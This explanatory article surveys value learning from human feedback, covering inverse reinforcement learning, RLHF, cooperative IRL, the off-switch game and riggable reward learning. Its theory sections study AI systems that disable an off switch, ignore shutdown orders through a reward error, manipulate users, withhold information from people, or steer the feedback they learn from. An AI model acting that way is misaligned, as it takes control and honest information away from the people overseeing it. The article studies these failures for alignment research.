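# Learning human values from feedback: human models, interaction and bias

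## Learning a person's values from what they do and say

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from evidence such as choices, corrections, ratings or statements, in order to act on it. Route planners learn from records of past trips, robots from demonstrations, and chatbots from people's ratings of answers. These systems observe only behaviour, not the values behind it, so their designers have to assume how a person with given values would behave. That assumption may be wrong, and once a system acts around people, it may change the behaviour it learns from.

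### Why designers learn a reward function

The usual mathematical setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or action. A *policy* gives the probability of each available action in each situation, or "state". Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The reward function for chess is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites chess as a case where a known reward was enough for superhuman play.

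Few everyday tasks have a reward as easy to specify as that of chess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write one that is high exactly when the egg is properly scrambled. A designer who guesses ends up with a proxy, and optimising it tends to produce behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer intended. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. The designer can patch the rule, test it and patch it again, which is how reward design ordinarily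 goes according to *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020). But people who cannot write the rule down can often still demonstrate the task, or at least recognise when someone has done it well, and learning methods use that ability.

The designer therefore leaves part of the reward function open and writes it as R(x; θ). The *reward parameter* θ is unknown and determines which reward function is the person's. It might be a single weight that trades speed against safety, or the millions of numbers inside a neural network. The learner assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ and revises them as evidence comes in (methods that use less computation keep only a single best guess). To revise them, it needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person with a given θ would act or answer. For example, someone who walks around a rug may care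 about the rug, or may have taken the first path that came to mind. The path looks the same either way, so the human model determines how strongly it counts as evidence that the person cares about the rug.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function. IRL's original model of the person assumed that they act optimally. The learner therefore keeps only the reward functions under which the observed behaviour does at least as well as any alternative.

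This approach has two problems. First, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell addressed this by picking the reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Second, people make mistakes, and a single wrong turn by an otherwise sensible driver is enough to rule out the driver's true reward function. Later researchers addressed this by modelling people as noisy choosers instead of perfect ones.

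The standard noisy chooser is *Boltzmann-rational*: the person picks better options more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to exp(β × value). Written out for an option c from a set of available options,

P(c | θ) = exp(β · R(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′; θ)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β stands for reliability. At β = 0 the person chooses at random and the choice carries no information. As β grows, the person almost always takes the best option, and the original assumption of optimal behaviour returns as a limiting case.

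There is more than one justification for this formula, and each implies a different interpretation of a surprising choice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula for a person who settles for options that are good enough on average. Of all the patterns of choice that meet that standard, it is the one that assumes the least additional structure. On this reading, a person who takes the worse option has fallen short of the best. Economists derive the same formula from models, surveyed by Rawat and Rust, in which the person always takes the best option, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see, so the choices only look random. Because the formula is the same in both cases, the learner cannot tell from the data whether a surprising choice was an error or reflected a value it left out.

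The formula also models limited knowledge poorly, because it assumes that a person values each option correctly and adds noise only afterwards, to the choice. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a person could be perfectly Boltzmann-rational only by estimating the value of each option perfectly.

#### One update, worked through

Suppose an assistant is inferring which drink a person prefers. It considers two values of θ. Under "prefers tea", tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, and under "prefers coffee" the numbers are reversed. The assistant starts with even odds and assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Then it observes the person take tea.

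If the person prefers tea, the probability of that choice is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.73. If the person prefers coffee, it is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹), about 0.27. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood and rescales so that the results sum to one:

P(prefers tea | took tea) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.73.

A second cup of tea raises the figure to about 0.88. If β were 5 instead of 1, the first cup alone would have raised it to 0.99, so the strength of the conclusion depends heavily on a number the designer chose.

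Now suppose that the cupboard held only tea. The person would have taken tea under either value of θ, so the assistant's probability should stay at 0.5. If the assistant wrongly assumes that coffee was available, ten mornings of tea raise that probability to 0.99995, and further mornings push it even further from 0.5. This is *misspecification*, a mismatch between the learner's assumptions and the truth that more data of the same kind may not correct. Jeon and colleagues warn about this version of it. They treat many kinds of behaviour, including demonstrations, spoken instructions and switching a robot off rather than leaving it running, as choices from a set of options. The learner often can't see this set, so it has to guess what else the person could have done.

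Even so, IRL is used in practice. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

### Comparisons, ratings and RLHF

Demonstrations require a person who can do the task, and nobody can easily demonstrate how a robot with many joints and a non-human body should move. Christiano and colleagues asked for less. They showed people two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. For clips A and B with total predicted rewards r(A) and r(B), their human model was

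P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. A difference of 1 again gives a probability of 0.73. The researchers fitted a neural network for r by making people's actual answers as probable as possible under the formula, then trained the robot's policy on the result. They also assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people misclick or lose attention even when one clip is plainly better. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

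The amendment accounts for errors that are equally likely in either direction, but not for errors that consistently favor one. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this family of methods, notes that the type and degree of a rater's irrationality or systematic bias are unknown to the learner, which can lead to poor inference of preferences.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models. It trains a system to produce outputs that score well under a reward model fitted to people's ratings or comparisons. The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built in three steps:

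1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on some 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and fitted a reward model r(x, y), which gives a score to answer y for prompt x. For each pair the fitting procedure minimises −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). That is the Bradley–Terry model once more.
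3. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to raise its score under r, with a penalty for drifting far from the model of step 1.

The penalty is needed because r is also a proxy, and optimising hard against it exposes its faults. The method worked well as judged by the contractors, who preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

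The human model in RLHF uses a single reward function, r, for everybody. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, but the formula cannot represent two people who want different things, so it treats their disagreement as noise around a single score. The raters were also mostly judging answers to other people's requests, and had to work out what the writer of each prompt had meant. Ouyang and colleagues state that the procedure fits the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not any broader notion of human values.

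A standard reward model also differs from the assistant in the tea example, which ended with a probability of 0.73, because it ends with a single fitted set of numbers. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) observe in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* that such a model therefore has no measure of how uncertain the learned preferences are. Without that measure, a system has no principled way to determine when it should ask. Their method adds an approximate measure for part of the network.

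Developers now use RLHF alongside other methods to finish training a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in November 2026, places it beside instruction tuning (step 1 above) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which bases its reward on a program's check of the answers. RLHF and related methods remain the main tool where quality is a matter of human judgement. One related method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it solves the same optimisation problem and keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

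### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In classical IRL, the robot only observes the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised two objections to this. First, a robot that infers from someone's morning routine that coffee is rewarding, and adopts that reward function as its own, will try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by having the robot pursue the person's reward on the person's behalf. The second objection is more fundamental. IRL assumes that people act as though no robot were there, but people who know that a machine is learning from them tend to change what they do. They slow down, point things out, or show it the spare coffee filters. Hadfield-Menell later said on the podcast AXRP that anyone whose new robot was watching would probably behave differently, and in many cases more informatively.

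Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), treats the person and the machine as two players in one game. "Assistance game" is often used as another name for it, though Hadfield-Menell uses that term for a wider class in which CIRL is the simplest case. A CIRL game consists of:

- S, a set of states of the world;
- two sets of actions, Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the robot;
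- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state given the present state and both actions;
- Θ, a set of possible reward parameters, of which only the human sees the true one, θ;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), a single reward function that pays both players the same amount;
- P₀(s₀, θ), a prior over the starting state and the reward parameter, which both players know;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards.

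The game starts with a state and a θ drawn from P₀. At each step, both players see the current state, choose actions, receive R, and see each other's actions. T then determines the next state. Both players' policies may depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the human's may also depend on θ.

An optimal pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the prior. The person's policy in such a pair may differ from the one that would be best if they acted alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair in which the players' choices depend only on the current state and the robot's probabilities over θ, so the robot needs no other memory of the past. Their proof converts the two-player game into a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state (a partially observable Markov decision process,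 or POMDP), which is hard to solve but far easier than the general two-player problem.

An optimal pair of policies is the best the human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. In the tea case, suppose the person chooses a cup while the robot watches, and the robot brews the next one. Under an optimal pair, the person always chooses the preferred drink and the robot's policy assumes this, so the robot learns the preference with certainty from one cup, whereas the Boltzmann assistant reached a probability of only 0.73. The robot's human model is now the human's policy from the optimal pair. Actual people have not agreed to follow that policy, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players is infeasible in reality.

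The earlier methods are special cases of CIRL. IRL is the robot's best response when the human demonstrates the task as an expert working alone would. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a CIRL game in which the human can only state preferences.

The definition also holds θ fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this by letting the preference differ from round to round. Its main guarantees, however, require the whole sequence of preferences to be set before play begins, so the person's preferences can change but the assistant's actions can't influence them.

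### Learning first, or learning while acting

A machine can learn a reward function before acting on it, or do both at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the first case with a two-phase version of their game. In the learning phase, the person and the robot take turns. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone and receives no further evidence about θ, so its best policy is to maximise reward for the average θ under its current probabilities. After one cup of tea, the assistant that assigns probability 0.73 to "prefers tea" should brew tea (expected value 0.73, against 0.27 for coffee). It has nothing to gain by influencing anyone's answers, because it will receive no more of them.

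In a single pass through RLHF, the comparisons are complete before step 3 begins, so the policy being trained cannot affect them. But developers can repeat steps 2 and 3, collecting new comparisons of the newest model's outputs, and some of InstructGPT's data came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. In Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments, these steps ran at the same time, so people were comparing clips while the policy was still changing.

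Fresh feedback improved performance and stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But Armstrong and colleagues argue that a system that maximises its reward while still learning it can raise its score in two ways: by doing the task better, or by influencing the person's feedback so that it learns an easier task. A full CIRL game always mixes learning with acting, but whether it has the same problem depends on details that tend to get lost when the problem is just called "bias".

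### Three things called bias

The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and the drinks example can illustrate each. A person might always take the first drink on the menu.

That habit is a bias in the psychologist's sense, a systematic error in the person's choices. The habit alone does not necessarily mislead anyone. An assistant whose human model includes it will learn nothing from the choice and keep its estimate at 0.5, which is correct given the evidence.

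An assistant that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person will instead put the probability that the person prefers tea at 0.73 if tea was listed first. The bias here is in the assistant's estimate and comes from a wrong human model. It can arise even when the person makes no error, as when the cupboard held only tea.

If the assistant writes the menu, it will conclude "probably tea" when it lists tea first and "probably coffee" when it lists coffee first. The learning process is then biased, or what Armstrong and colleagues call *riggable*, meaning that its expected conclusion about the reward function depends on how the learner acts. They also define a stricter standard, an *uninfluenceable* process, which only discovers facts that the learner's actions cannot alter. A process can be riggable even when no person is faulty, for example if the learner can choose which of two people with different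 tastes to ask and treats the answer as final.

In the menu example, the assistant cannot detect the problem using its own human model. Under that model, the person is equally likely to take tea or coffee whatever the order of the menu, so the expected conclusion is 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.5 in both cases. The same is true of any learner that applies Bayes' rule to a fixed θ, because under its own probabilities it never expects an action to shift its conclusion in either direction. Recognizing that the order of the menu decides the result requires knowing how the person really chooses.

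CIRL and related methods are unbiased in this third sense if their assumptions hold, including that the human model is correct and that the machine cannot influence θ. The central question is whether they remain unbiased in practice, where people make systematic errors, the human model captures those errors only partly, and the machine's actions affect what people say and perhaps what they want.

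## Theory: what is gained when person and machine act together

A robot that watches someone work alone learns only what that person's ordinary behaviour reveals. If the person takes the robot into account, and the robot allows for this, the same few actions can carry much more information. A robot whose only reward is the person's reward also has a reason to let that person correct it. These two points make up the theoretical case for CIRL, and researchers have proved versions of both under assumptions about how people behave and how well the designers have done their job.

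### Why a person should teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small game about office supplies to prove that people can do better than acting as though the robot weren't there, as classical IRL assumes they do. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends.

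Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot using IRL would then infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own turn but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

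The same arithmetic gives the person's best rule. Making two staples, followed by 90 more, is worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each, followed by 50 of each, is worth 51 whatever θ is. Making one of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.55). An expert working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared two simulated demonstrators who steered a robot around a grid. The expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there. The teacher chose a path that would convey the whole reward function, and in the illustrated example it visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot learned more from the teacher on all three measures, including how much reward it later lost through not knowing θ. The robot used ordinary IRL in both conditions,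 so the gain came entirely from the demonstrator. But the teacher was a program that fully knew the robot's learning algorithm, and few human users would.

Teaching also worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. A robot that expected perfect behaviour predicted the same path for many different values of θ, so the teacher could not distinguish those values through a demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to teach, which violates the assumption that IRL rests on.

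### Reading actions as teaching

If people choose their actions to teach, the robot should interpret those actions as teaching. In the office-supplies game, it should take one paperclip and one staple to mean that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55, not that θ is exactly 0.5. The literature calls a person who chooses actions for what they convey *pedagogic*, and a robot that interprets them as chosen for that purpose *pragmatic*.

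A robot that does not do this is limited in what it can infer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, demonstrate this limit with building blocks. A person and a robot take turns adding to a tower that is two blocks high, and each will add one more block. The person wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side of the tower, or a tall shape, which needs one on top and one at the side.

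Say the robot gives the low shape a probability of 0.2, and the person, who does want the low shape, puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is working alone will reason that someone who wanted the low shape was certain to make that move. Someone who wanted the tall shape could have placed the two blocks in either order, and so would have made it half the time. Bayes' rule gives

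P(low | side) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person has no move that gets them what they want, because the alternative, starting on top, fits only the tall shape.

In general, a robot that starts with probability b on the low shape ends with probability 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below 1/3. This calculation assumes that the person never errs, so greater care cannot raise the final probability. In *One Step to Alignment*, Lazarski (2026) describes this as a hard bound on what a passive observer can infer, however rational the person is. The bound arises whenever every best move for one goal is also a best move for another.

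The ceiling disappears if the person and the robot reason about each other. A person who wants the tall shape does better to start on top, because that leaves the robot in no doubt and makes a mistake less likely. Only someone who wants the low shape then has a reason to start at the side. A robot that follows this reasoning one step further will conclude from a block at the side that the person wants the low shape, even if it gave that a probability of only 0.01 beforehand. Someone who wants the tall shape also loses nothing by placing the top block first as a signal.

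Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game *action-separable* if every goal has its own signalling actions and signalling does not reduce the reward. They proved that in such games one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies for the whole game. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side, whereas a general CIRL game requires solving a POMDP. The office-supplies game is not action-separable, because the person has only three actions with which to signal infinitely many values of θ, and signalling reduces the reward.

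The robot's certainty is justified only if the person is teaching. If someone wants the tall shape but puts the first block at the side without thinking about the robot, which is a good first move, the pragmatic robot will conclude that they want the low shape and will spoil the tower. The passive robot in the example above would have put its block on top and finished the right shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised such doubts, but reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control over the result, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This responsiveness helps people who know what their actions will convey, but it can hurt those who don't.

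The two players also need a way to arrive at matching policies, since nobody can program the person. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied players who learn to coordinate over many rounds, and gave the first algorithms proven to do this efficiently. Earlier algorithms, including AssistanceZero, had no such proof. Over time, the pair's average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are the same, which most computer scientists believe is false.

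Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to value learning. First, the person must follow a prescribed learning algorithm, although the assistant may use any algorithm from a broad family. Second, the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas a value learner normally has to infer it.

### The off-switch game

An ordinary reinforcement learner with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason. In their game, a robot can take an action but does not know its value to a human. The robot can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

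Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in the classical result that free information never hurts a decision-maker. Here, the information is the human's choice. A switch that blocked the action at random 40 percent of the time would carry no information. Leaving it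 connected would cut the expected value of the action from 2 to 1.2, so the robot would do better to disable it.

Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This exceeds 2, the value of acting at once, only when e is below 0.4, the robot's own probability of being wrong about the action. In general, when the stakes are equal, a robot that thinks an action is probably good should wait only if the human is less likely to err than it is. A robot that is 95 percent sure should defer only to someone who errs less than one time in twenty, and a robot that is certain should defer only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

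They also worked out the case where the robot's belief about the action's value U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(override).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead, and π′ is its slope. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's approval closely follows the action's value. The second is the robot's expected loss if overrides of its best guess were independent of U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the calculation to arbitrary beliefs and other patterns of human error.

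In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what its evidence justified. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

They also point out that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about the action. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn the action's value from that source and then decide for itself.

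### Orders, and robots with incomplete models

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extended the argument from a single decision to a long series of orders. Their robot hears an order, updates its probabilities over θ, and does whatever is best for the average θ, even if the person ordered something else. They proved that in expectation this robot never does worse than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never gives a mistaken order. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

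The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. In simulations with ten features the person might care about, Milli and colleagues either removed some features from the robot's model or added irrelevant ones. With features missing, the robot disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than it would have by always obeying. For instance, a robot that cannot represent a dislike of noise will treat an order to take the quiet, longer route as a mistake. With extra features, the robot at first obeyed more than it needed to, but it eventually reached the best possible performance. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model with too many features over one with too few.

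They also found a way for the robot to detect missing features. The robot estimates θ by picking the value that makes the orders so far most probable. Some value of θ can explain almost any single order, so a robot using this method should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. Their robot obeyed its first ten orders regardless, but it also fitted θ to each order separately and checked whether it would have chosen the same action. If it often disagreed, it kept obeying from then on. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

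Another advantage of the simple method is that its choices stay the same if the robot misjudges how often the person errs, whereas the theoretically optimal robot's choices can change.

### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed a case in which no order can reveal the machine's mistake to it. The machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. Here θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the machine compute the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person orders and whatever it concludes about θ.

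In half of these cases, or 5 percent of all cases, θ is 1 and the person loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95 percent of cases cannot make up the loss.

An off switch does not help if the machine decides for itself whether to respond to it. Suppose the machine has chosen the risky action, and the person can order it to shut down before the harm is done. Shutting down is worth 0, and the machine calculates that carrying on is worth at least 2. The order may change its probabilities over θ, but shutting down looks worse to the machine under either value of θ.

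The outcome changes if the designers hard-code the response, so that the machine shuts down when told to without calculating anything. The person first orders the safe action. A correctly programmed machine obeys, which is worth 1. A faulty one starts on the risky action, the person orders it to shut down, and the result is 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This remedy also fails if the machine has a route that avoids the point where the person can stop it, because the faulty version will take that route and the expected loss returns. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down does not help either, since even a correctly programmed machine would then have a reason to cause its own shutdown, and the person would gain nothing from either kind.

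Both deference theorems assume that the robot's probabilities over θ are correct given its evidence. That requires a correct prior and a reward function R(x; θ) that describes the person for some value of θ. Carey's faulty robot has the correct prior but the wrong reward function. Because it is uncertain about θ but not about the function, more orders will not correct this misspecification.

Carey chose the 10 percent figure for illustration, so it is not an estimate of how common such errors are. The argument is that people need a shutdown button when everything else has failed, and a guarantee that depends on an error-free prior and reward function may not hold then.

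Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic, at least about catastrophic cases. Thorstad argues that an urgent request to shut down is strong evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and presents CIRL as a standard solution that uses this evidence. On this view, anyone who expects machines to resist must show that the machines would be badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, even after people had stated those preferences emphatically. Carey's sign error is such a confusion. The disagreement therefore depends on how often such errors would survive into a finished system, and neither author gives a measured rate.

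Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, later set out conditions under which CIRL does respect shutdown. They proved that a CIRL agent will shut down whenever that would be better for the person, judged on the information the person has, if:

- the agent can tell from its observations what the person values;
- its own decision settles whether it shuts down;
- the person never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed;
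- the agent knows everything the person has observed.

An agent can meet this standard without doing as it is told. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, still works out what the user values, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It shuts down whenever it should, but the user no longer controls it.

The agent will follow a careful person's actual instructions only if further conditions hold. It must not shut down every time, and shutting down must do the person no harm on average. It must also remain uncertain enough about the person's values that it cannot dismiss a request to shut down as a mistake. Carey and Everitt state that their assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances. These results do not cover Carey's faulty machine, because they assume an agent that maximises the person's actual reward.

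### When the assistant knows things the person does not

In CIRL as first defined, both players see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied games in which each player sees only part of it. They found three separate reasons why an assistant that fully shares the person's goals might still limit what the person observes, even when it could show them more without giving anything up.

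First, the assistant may hide information because it has no other way to convey something it knows. Suppose a person is about to install one of several versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which versions will work with the person's other software. If the assistant cannot send messages, its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions from the list. A person who knows how the assistant filters the list learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues proved that a free and unlimited channel from the assistant to the person removes this incentive to hide information, because the assistant can tell the person which versions work.

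The second reason is to find out what the person wants. Someone choosing between two computers for a job may care a great deal whether a machine has a graphics processor, and very little about the brand of its main processor. If neither machine has a graphics processor, the choice tells the assistant nothing about the stronger preference. The assistant can learn it by making one of the machines look as though it has one. Here a channel from assistant to person does not help, because the missing information is the person's. Emmons and colleagues proved that channels in both directions remove this incentive as well as the first. (Whether a CIRL agent could also manipulate the reward it learns is a separate dispute.)

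Human error gives the assistant a third reason to withhold information, and no communication channel removes this reason, since it can arise even when neither side has anything to tell the other. In their example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual shows which setting is better and what it is worth, while a short summary shows only which is better, so its reader expects the better setting to be worth 4. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the summary gives an expected reward of about 3.93 and the manual about 3.86, so the assistant should withhold the manual.

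The difference is small and comes from the Boltzmann formula, under which people err most when two options are close in value. A person who has read the manual knows when the stakes are low and then chooses carelessly. The example proves that a well-meaning assistant that models people this way can have a reason to withhold information, but not that real people would choose better with less information.

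The theorems about channels also assume that sending a message carries no penalty and that the recipient understands it. Emmons and colleagues expect both assumptions to sometimes fail in practice, so they think the first two incentives will matter even for assistants that can send text messages.

Communication can also weaken deference. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave the human and the robot in the off-switch game different private information. More communication never reduced the reward that the best pair of policies could earn. But in some games, adding a channel of limited capacity made the optimal robot defer to the human less often. Designers who choose the policy with the highest expected reward may therefore end up with a robot that people control less.

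## Theory: when the learner can steer what it learns

The deference theorems treat the person's values as a fixed fact, θ, which the machine estimates by Bayes' rule. Many learning rules are cruder. For example, a machine may adopt whatever reward function its user confirms, so what it learns can depend on which user it asked and what it did beforehand. If the machine also tries to score well under the reward function it learns, it benefits from learning an easy one. Rohin Shah, summarising work on this problem in the Alignment Newsletter, notes that *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already raised it. Armstrong and colleagues defined the problem exactly, so that a given learning rule can be checked for it.

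### Learning as a rule from histories to reward functions

In their setting, an agent takes n actions and receives an observation after each. The full record is a *history*, h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ. An *environment* μ gives the probability of each observation, given everything before it. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior ξ over the possibilities. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history.

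A *reward-learning process* ρ is any rule that assigns probabilities P(R | h, ρ) to reward functions R given a complete history h. The definition is deliberately broad and includes rules that people wouldn't ordinarily call learning, such as one that picks the reward function based on the agent's own last action.

The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value, where

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h).

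The policy affects this sum twice over, because the history determines both how much reward each R gives and which R does the scoring.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent for career advice. The parent answers "banker" or "doctor", and the child treats the answer as final. Success comes more easily in banking, so the banker reward function R_B gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function R_D gives only 1, whichever parent the child asked. The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the answer the mother would give and the second is the father's.

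### One rule, three priors

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment settles the reward function and the agent's history serves only as evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be some η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every R and every history h,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

The weaker condition, *unriggable*, concerns averages. Let e(h) be the average reward function after a complete history h, weighted by the probabilities that ρ assigns. (Reward functions can be averaged like numbers, one history at a time.) A process is unriggable if, from any partial history hₘ onwards, the expected value of e,

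Σₕ P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) · e(h),

is the same for every policy π. This makes it possible to define e for partial histories too, and for every action a the definition gives

e(hₘ) = Σₒ P(o | hₘa, ξ) · e(hₘao).

In other words, the agent's current expectation equals the average of what it will expect after the next observation, whatever it does next. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. The usual example is a gambler's fortune in a series of fair bets, since no choice of bet changes the expected total. In the career example, the probability of "banker" before the child asks a parent must equal its expected probability afterward, whichever parent the child asks.

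The child's rule can meet both conditions, one of them or neither, depending on the prior:

| What the child believes about the answers | P(banker) if it asks the mother | P(banker) if it asks the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree: BB or DD, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
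| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, η assigns R_B to BB and R_D to DD. The child can find out which of these two worlds it is in by asking either parent.

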